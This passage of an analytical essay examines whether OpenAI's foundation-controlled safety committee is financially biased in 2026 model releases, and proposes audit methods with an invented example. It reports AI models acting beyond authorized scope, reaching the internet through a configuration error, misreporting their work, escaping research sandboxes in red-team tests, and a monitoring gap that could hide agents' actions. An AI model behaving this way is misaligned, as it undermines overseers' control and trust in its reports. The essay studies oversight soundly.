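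Outside experts gave the measures mixed reviews. Adam Gleave, head of the safety organization FAR.AI, thought they would probably be enough to stop current agents from causing harm if OpenAI carried them out well. Brianna Rosen of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy replied that "pacing buys time, not safety", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*. She added that nobody can improvise an effective pacing strategy during a crisis.

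### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August and formally rated Astra as Critical on 1 September. It began releasing Astra two days later, less than four weeks after it first warned that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* says that Astra, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company says it strengthened its protections against both misuse by people and harmful actions by the model itself. It also isolated its internal work on Astra more strictly.

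The Preparedness Framework offered little guidance on whether these protections were sufficient, because it didn't specify safeguards for Critical models. OpenAI had last updated it in April 2025 and had promised to update it again before any model became Critical, but hadn't done so when it rated Astra. Not For Private Gain objects that the company was improvising its protections instead of following standards it had written in advance. The group also cites a report, which it describes as a rumor, that Astra uses a new technique that makes it smarter and cheaper to run but harder to monitor.

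The committee had no written standard to apply, so its judgment should have mattered more than in any earlier release. Kolter's testimony implies that the committee does a final review before a launch, so it presumably reviewed Astra and let the release go ahead. No one has disclosed whether the committee asked for more tests or imposed conditions, or whether its members disagreed. Paul Christiano had no vote because he joined six days after the release began.

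The committee's approval of Astra isn't by itself evidence that the endowment biases the veto. Astra is close to the case that most worries people who think it does, because the model was valuable to the company and the victims of a cyberattack using it would mostly be outsiders. But the abilities that help attackers find flaws also help defenders repair them, and a committee with no financial stake might have reached the same decision. An analyst would need to see the test results and the committee's reasons to judge whether the endowment influenced the decision.

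### The model OpenAI held back

Later in September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards. By the end of the month it had also disclosed that its agents had visited US government websites without authorization.

On 28 September, during this pause, OpenAI announced that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorized scope and for telling users accurately what work it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain said a model that gives up easily is of little use, but one that persists when it meets an obstacle may do things nobody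 authorized. GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less often than earlier models, but it didn't stay within limits well enough for OpenAI to release it.

This is the clearest known case in which OpenAI finished a model and refused to sell it for safety reasons. Beaumont, in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, attributes the decision to concerns that the company's researchers raised. Neither account mentions the committee, which may have asked for the decision, approved it or merely learned of it.

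The refusal was more expensive because OpenAI was seeking money from investors that month. But customers could still buy GPT-6 Astra, which was less than four weeks old, so the company lost the advantage of an improved model but kept the sales of the existing one. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait, because a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work can delete a customer's files or embarrass the company in front of its largest buyers. A committee that cared only about money might therefore have refused the release too, as in the earlier example of a harm that falls mainly on the company.

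The announcement came a day before the heads of several AI companies were due to meet President Trump, when a show of restraint could be politically useful. But The Wall Street Journal reported the decision first, so OpenAI may not have chosen the date.

Christiano had joined the committee 19 days earlier, having written that the industry wasn't on track to control its risks. No public evidence connects his arrival with the refusal, and the flaws that Jain described would have been visible to the company's own testers.

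### From October to December 2026

OpenAI resumed training its most capable models on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it asked teams of agents to try to escape from its research systems. Some succeeded by using previously unknown flaws, and OpenAI repaired these and cut off internet access. It said it had found no route to the internet that an agent could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors.

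The company announced the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened, so outsiders couldn't question whether the new safeguards were sufficient before training resumed. A day earlier, two safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, had reported weaknesses they found in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

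OpenAI continued to release other models while GPT-6.1 Astra was held back. Its *Deployment safety* page lists safety documents for GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-6.1 Terra, along with October updates to smaller models.

On 17 November, 50 days after that decision, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. California had sued the company the day before over the attack on Hugging Face. Mint's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the release came days before Anthropic was due to list on the stock market, and while OpenAI was still raising money. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promised better results on demanding tasks at lower cost.

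GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol both reached the Critical level for hacking and the High level for biology and chemistry, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), a Russian news article. Astra was OpenAI's first public model with a High rating for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up the development of new AI. The company expanded monitoring and tightened filters for dangerous requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a section on "blocker deception", which presumably concerns whether the model is honest about what stops it from finishing a task. If so, OpenAI tested for a fault similar to one of those that had kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market.

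The self-improvement rating concerns Christiano's greatest worry. In his personal statement, he warned that automated AI research could make AI progress accelerate very quickly, and that people might then lose control of it. Raj, in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, quotes his prediction that humanity would permanently lose control of a superintelligence built without better methods of keeping AI in line with human intentions. Christiano was on the committee when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, but his view of that decision isn't public.

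Blocking the release might not have reduced this danger much, because a model that speeds up AI research can do so inside OpenAI even if customers cannot buy it. To address his concern, the committee would need to control how the company uses its own models, and it is unclear whether the unpublished approval contract allows that.

The committee appears to have published no statement about any of these decisions between October and early December. The closest is Christiano's September post, which he wrote as an individual.

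### Restraint by the committee or by managers

This record can be read as support for the present structure. In 2026, while preparing to list its shares, OpenAI gave up several weeks of training time on its most capable models, spent heavily on monitoring and refused to sell a finished model. If the Foundation's wealth made refusals impossible, none of this should have happened. Kolter's testimony that the committee got its delays without opposition fits this reading.

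The opposing reading is that managers made the decisions, and that the decisions are almost no evidence about the veto. The company's staff explained every pause and the refusal to release GPT-6.1 Astra. They had reasons to be careful that any AI company would have, such as angry customers, possible lawsuits and the risk of stricter laws. Anthropic has also slowed some releases, though no foundation with a similar stake controls it. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) is skeptical even of the restraint, observing that both companies had slowed or paused some work but neither was stopping.

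The second explanation fits the decisions of 2026 better because it doesn't require a hidden intervention by the committee. But the lack of public statements is weaker evidence against an intervention than it seems. The committee's proceedings are confidential, and Kolter said it usually works by asking questions before a final review. If it had asked for more data on GPT-6.1 Astra and the company had then decided not to release the model, the public announcement could have been the same.

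Managers may also hold a model back because they expect the committee to refuse it. Kolter's access to OpenAI Group's board meetings lets him raise doubts long before a formal review. A veto that worked this way would rarely leave a record, so a small number of formal refusals would prove little about its strength.

Nobody has shown that this happened in 2026, however, and the managers' caution can't replace the committee's. The veto is for cases where the company wants to release a model and the committee thinks it shouldn't. Kolter's two requests may have been such cases, but he testified before the attack on Hugging Face and before the release of any model rated Critical. Since then, the known disagreements have been about how soon OpenAI's own staff should have stopped a test or a training run. If the committee has opposed the company over a valuable model since the Foundation received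 its shares, neither has said so publicly.

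## How to test a release decision for financial influence

If the committee rarely refuses a release, that can mean either that its veto is weak or that managers take it seriously, so counting refusals is not enough to check the committee.

Suppose a company develops 100 models, and 20 of them are too dangerous to release. Managers who expect a strict committee might hold back 18 of the 20. The committee then reviews 82 models and refuses two, or 2.4 percent. Managers who expect a lenient committee submit all 100, and the committee refuses only the two worst, or 2 percent. The refusal rates are nearly the same, but the lenient committee lets 18 dangerous models reach the public.

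### Why counting takes too long

Counting would take too long even if managers submitted every model. Suppose an unbiased committee would hold back 20 percent of releases and a biased one 10 percent. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, from the US standards institute, gives a formula for the number of decisions, *N*, needed to tell them apart:

*N* = ((*a*√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + *b*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₀ − *p*₁))²

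Here *p*₀ is the unbiased rate, 0.2, and *p*₁ is the biased rate, 0.1. Setting *a* to 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent. Setting *b* to 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the bias (80 percent power). The result is ((1.96 × 0.4 + 0.84 × 0.3) / 0.1)², or about 107 decisions. An analyst who tested only for too few refusals would still need 83.

At ten major releases a year, collecting 107 decisions would take almost eleven years. To detect a smaller bias, such as one that lowered the refusal rate from 20 to 19 percent, the analyst would need about 12,400 decisions.

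Looking for a long run of approvals is an unreliable shortcut because it would usually miss the bias. An unbiased committee that refuses 20 percent of releases would approve 14 in a row only about 4 percent of the time, so such a run would look suspicious. But the biased committee would produce that run only 23 percent of the time. The test also relies on the 20 percent figure, and nobody knows how often an unbiased committee would refuse.

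The formula also assumes that every release has the same chance of refusal and that one decision doesn't affect the next, according to the manual for *power oneproportion*, a command in the statistics program Stata. Neither assumption holds for AI models, because they grow more capable and developers test new ones for faults found in earlier ones. A reviewer therefore has to examine how the committee reached individual decisions.

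### The records a reviewer needs

| Question | Records needed |
|---|---|
| Did the committee fix its safety standard before it knew the results? | Dated versions of the standard, the test plan and the first results |
| Did valuation or fundraising material reach the members? | Papers and messages sent to each member, including through OpenAI Group's board |
| Did valuable and less valuable models face the same standard? | Sales forecasts, test results and release conditions for each model |
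| Did approvals cluster before funding rounds? | Dates of reviews, approvals and talks with investors |
| Who proposed any delay, and did members record their reasons and disagreements? | Staff recommendations, the committee's questions, draft and final minutes |
| Did harms after release match the forecasts? | Forecasts written before release, and later logs of incidents and misuse |

Auditors have long had to document judgments that someone else may later question. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's *AS 1215* requires records that let an experienced auditor with no connection to the work understand what the team did, found and concluded. Anyone who adds to the file later must record the date, their name and the reason. If the file leaves doubt about whether the team did the necessary work, a spoken explanation isn't enough to resolve it.

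A reviewer of the committee could apply the same rules, relying on documents from before the release and using members' later accounts only to clarify those documents. The PCAOB warns that missing records cast doubt on whether the work was done. But they don't prove financial influence, since part-time directors without staff may keep poor minutes.

The disclosures that Not For Private Gain requested in September 2026 would supply some of these records. The group wants details of the committee's delays and of what the committee knew about incidents. It also wants to know how directors who sit on both boards handled actual conflicts, and whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyer. But none of the request's eight topics directly covers the financial material that members received or the test results for each model. A reviewer would have to ask for those separately, and an attorney general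 is more likely to get them than an outside analyst.

### Whether the standard came first

A committee that sees the results before it sets the limit can choose a limit that the model passes. The reviewer should therefore compare the date the committee set the limit with the date of the first results.

A later change to the standard can be innocent, because the tests may have revealed a mistake in it, such as counting harmless answers as dangerous. In that case the committee should be able to describe the mistake and should apply the correction to later models too. The direction of the change also matters, since a committee that tightens its limit after seeing the results is unlikely to be favoring the release.

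An early date for a limit can also be misleading, because staff often test unfinished versions of a model and may know roughly how it will perform when they propose the limit. The reviewer needs the dates of those early tests as well as the final ones.

OpenAI also has more than one policy the committee could apply. In May 2026 it published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's AI safety law and European rules. Not For Private Gain describes it as a weaker version of the Preparedness Framework. The older Preparedness Framework makes an internal Safety Advisory Group responsible for judging whether safeguards are sufficient and commits OpenAI to working with outside testers. The newer framework doesn't give the group that responsibility and says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input. If the committee relied on the newer framework for a valuable model, the reviewer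 should find out when and why it did so.

### Financial material and pressure

The PCAOB's *AS 2401*, on fraud, lists circumstances that can push managers to misstate a company's accounts, including a need for new financing to stay competitive and a pending deal that poor results could damage. It also warns auditors about managers who impose unreasonable deadlines or restrict access to people and information.

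OpenAI needs new financing almost constantly, so a reviewer can't use that need to distinguish one release from another. Deadlines and restricted access are more useful signs because they vary between releases. If the committee usually has three weeks and unrestricted access to the testers, but gets four days and a summary for one valuable model, the reviewer should ask who decided to limit the review.

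Finding an investor presentation in a member's inbox proves little, because three members probably also help direct OpenAI Group and need such papers for that job. It would be more worrying if someone had attached the presentation to the safety papers, or if the committee had discussed both at one meeting. Finding no investor papers doesn't clear the committee either, because members can read about a funding round in the news. The same standard notes that even auditors often find it difficult to determine intent, particularly when the matter involves estimates.

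### Comparing valuable and less valuable models

Economists who study discrimination test whether a decision-maker holds different groups to different standards. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) describes two common methods. In lending, a benchmark test compares approval rates across groups, and an outcome test compares repayment rates among approved borrowers. If approved Black borrowers repay more often than approved white borrowers, the bank may have held Black applicants to a higher standard.

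For AI models, a benchmark test would show whether the committee approves valuable models more often than others. An outcome test would show whether the valuable models it approves do more harm after release. Either test can suggest bias where there is none. Approval rates will differ if one group of models is safer. The outcome test can mislead even when the committee holds every model to the same limit. Suppose it approves every model with less than a 1 percent chance of serious harm. If most of the valuable models it approves have a chance near 0.9 percent and most of the others near 0.1 percent, the valuable ones will do serious harm about nine times as often.

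Statisticians call this infra-marginality, because the average approved case can be far from the limit. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) examined 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that infra-marginality can give misleading results in practice.

Gaebler and Goel proved that combining the two tests removes much of the problem. If a bank approves one group less often and that group's approved borrowers also repay more often, the bank is holding the group to a stricter standard. Similarly, the committee would be showing bias toward valuable AI models if it approved them more often and the approved ones also did more harm. In the example with the 1 percent limit, the committee would probably refuse more of the valuable models, since more of them come close to the limit. Valuable models would then have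 a lower approval rate, so the combined test would not indicate bias in their favor.

The proof assumes that one group's share of the cases steadily rises or steadily falls as the estimated risk rises. This is likely when risk is about equally hard to judge in both groups, but a powerful new AI model is probably harder to judge than a cheaper version of an old one. Gaebler and Goel also had 2.8 million police stops to test, whereas a reviewer of the committee might have only a dozen releases.

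With so few cases, the reviewer can look for pairs of models that had similar test results but different commercial value, and compare the safeguards and delays the committee required. How the reviewer defines "similar" can still skew the comparison. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) warns against adjusting for too few factors or too many. For example, if the reviewer ignores the models' hacking ability, stricter safeguards on a more dangerous model may look like bias. But comparing only models that managers rated equally "strategic" may hide bias, because that rating could already reflect expected sales.

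A valuable model may also be more useful to the public, which is an innocent reason to treat it more leniently. The committee should then describe that benefit in its reasons without relying on sales.

### Approvals before funding rounds

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to review urgent drugs within six months and, since 1997, most others within ten. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found that approvals piled up just before these deadlines. Drugs approved then were more likely to have safety problems later, possibly because the deadlines cut short the final discussions.

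KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress More Likely To...* gives figures from an earlier study by Carpenter. Of 97 drugs approved near the deadline, 14 percent later had severe safety problems, compared with 3 percent of 216 others. FDA officials and political scientists have debated the study, and Carpenter said that nobody could point to a single drug and claim that two more months would have made the difference. Still, the FDA's reviewers own no part of the drugmakers, so a deadline may lead to worse decisions even when the people deciding have no financial stake.

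The committee might rush to approve models before a funding round closes. To check, a reviewer could count the approvals in the two months before each closing, using the dates when the committee approved the models rather than when customers got them. If those periods made up a quarter of the time reviewed and the committee approved eight models, about two approvals would be expected to fall within them by chance. Four or more would do so by chance about 11 percent of the time, so even twice the expected number is weak evidence.

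Releases can cluster around funding rounds for innocent reasons. Companies like to raise money when they have something new to show, so the release may determine the date of the round. And when fundraising lasts for months, as OpenAI's did in late 2026, almost any release will fall within it. There are stronger grounds for suspicion if the committee spent less time reviewing models due before a round, or left more of its questions about them unanswered.

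### Delays, dissent and reasons

The reviewer needs the safety staff's first recommendation, before managers edited it, and the questions the committee asked to learn whether managers delayed a model on their own or because they expected a refusal. These records could show, for example, that staff wanted a six-week delay, managers offered two weeks, and the committee accepted without asking why.

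The PCAOB requires auditors to keep significant evidence that contradicts their conclusion and to record how they settled disagreements. A team member who still disagrees at the end should document that disagreement. The committee could do the same, so that a reviewer could check whether the majority had answered the objections.

The reviewer should compare the committee's stated reasons with the test results and check whether it used similar reasons for other models. The vote alone doesn't show whether the committee was independent, because members who vote unanimously may have resolved their doubts by asking for more tests, and members who record a dissent may be protecting their reputations while knowing that the release will go ahead.

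### Forecasts and later harm

One disaster doesn't prove that the committee was careless. If it correctly judged that ten models each had a 1 percent chance of causing serious harm, there would still be nearly a 10 percent chance that at least one would do so. Likewise, a model that does no harm may still have been too risky to release.

Minor harms are more informative because they happen often enough to count. The company could forecast how many customers will get past a model's filters in six months, or how often its agents will exceed their instructions. If forecasting errors were equally likely in either direction, there would be only a 1 in 64 chance that six valuable models in a row would all do more harm than forecast. A superseded version of the PCAOB fraud standard similarly told auditors to consider whether estimates that were each reasonable might together indicate bias.

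But the six errors may not be independent, because the models may share a faulty monitoring system. Models with more users will also have more incidents, and those incidents will be easier to notice. The reviewer should therefore compare harm per user and check the less valuable models too. If the company underestimated the harm from those models by just as much, it probably has a forecasting problem rather than a financial bias.

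The forecasts usually come from the company, and committee members may rely on them too much. The PCAOB's *Audit Focus* warns that auditors may anchor on management's estimates and give too much weight to evidence that confirms them. Committee members could reduce this risk by writing down their own forecasts before they see the company's.

### An invented release

In this invented example, a foundation controls an AI company, Dunmore, and owns a quarter of its shares. A five-member committee of the foundation's board must approve Dunmore's releases. On 3 March the committee decides that Dunmore may release its next model, D-4, only if testers get it to produce a working cyberattack in no more than 2 of 100 attempts.

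On 12 May the testers succeed 6 times. The safety staff ask for a four-week delay, managers object, and the committee grants one week. After engineers add filters, the testers succeed 3 times. On 20 May the committee raises the limit to 4, and on 24 May it approves the release by four votes to one. Dunmore closes a funding round six days later. A reviewer examines the decision the following year.

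| Question | Finding | Does it suggest influence? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fixed first? | The committee doubled the limit after seeing the results | Yes |
| Financial material? | On 19 May, two members received an investor presentation that valued Dunmore 8 percent higher if D-4 launched before the round closed | Yes |
| Same standard? | In January the committee had raised the same limit from 2 to 4 for a cheap library-catalogue model that also scored 3 | No |
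| Clustering? | Three of eight approvals came shortly before funding rounds, when chance would predict two | No |
| Delay and dissent? | The minutes record the dissent, but the majority's answer is dated 4 June, after the release | Partly |
| Harms as forecast? | Dunmore forecast up to 10 cases of misuse in six months, and 9 occurred | No |

The reviewer shouldn't just add up the answers, because some are much weaker evidence than others. Nine minor cases of misuse reveal little about the chance of a rare, serious attack. Three approvals out of eight is too few to show a pattern in either direction. The January decision is better evidence in the committee's favor, because the committee relaxed the limit when little money was involved. But the catalogue model was less capable, so attacks using it would probably have done less damage.

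Most suspiciously, the limit changed a day after the investor presentation arrived, so the reviewer looks for earlier drafts. The reviewer finds that a safety employee had proposed the new limit on 14 May, explaining that some of the successful attacks worked only on outdated software that hardly anyone still used. The presentation can't have prompted this proposal, but the employee owned Dunmore shares and may have known about the funding round.

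The reviewer asks outside testers to examine the three attacks that succeeded after engineers added the filters. One works only on the outdated software. The other two are real, so D-4 would have met the original limit if the committee had corrected the test. The committee didn't know this when it voted to double the limit for every kind of attack.

The reviewer concludes that the release was defensible but that the committee weakened its standard without a good enough reason. They can't tell from the records whether the investor presentation made the four members more willing to accept the change. The reviewer recommends restoring the limit of 2 with a corrected test, and keeping fundraising papers from committee members while they review a model.
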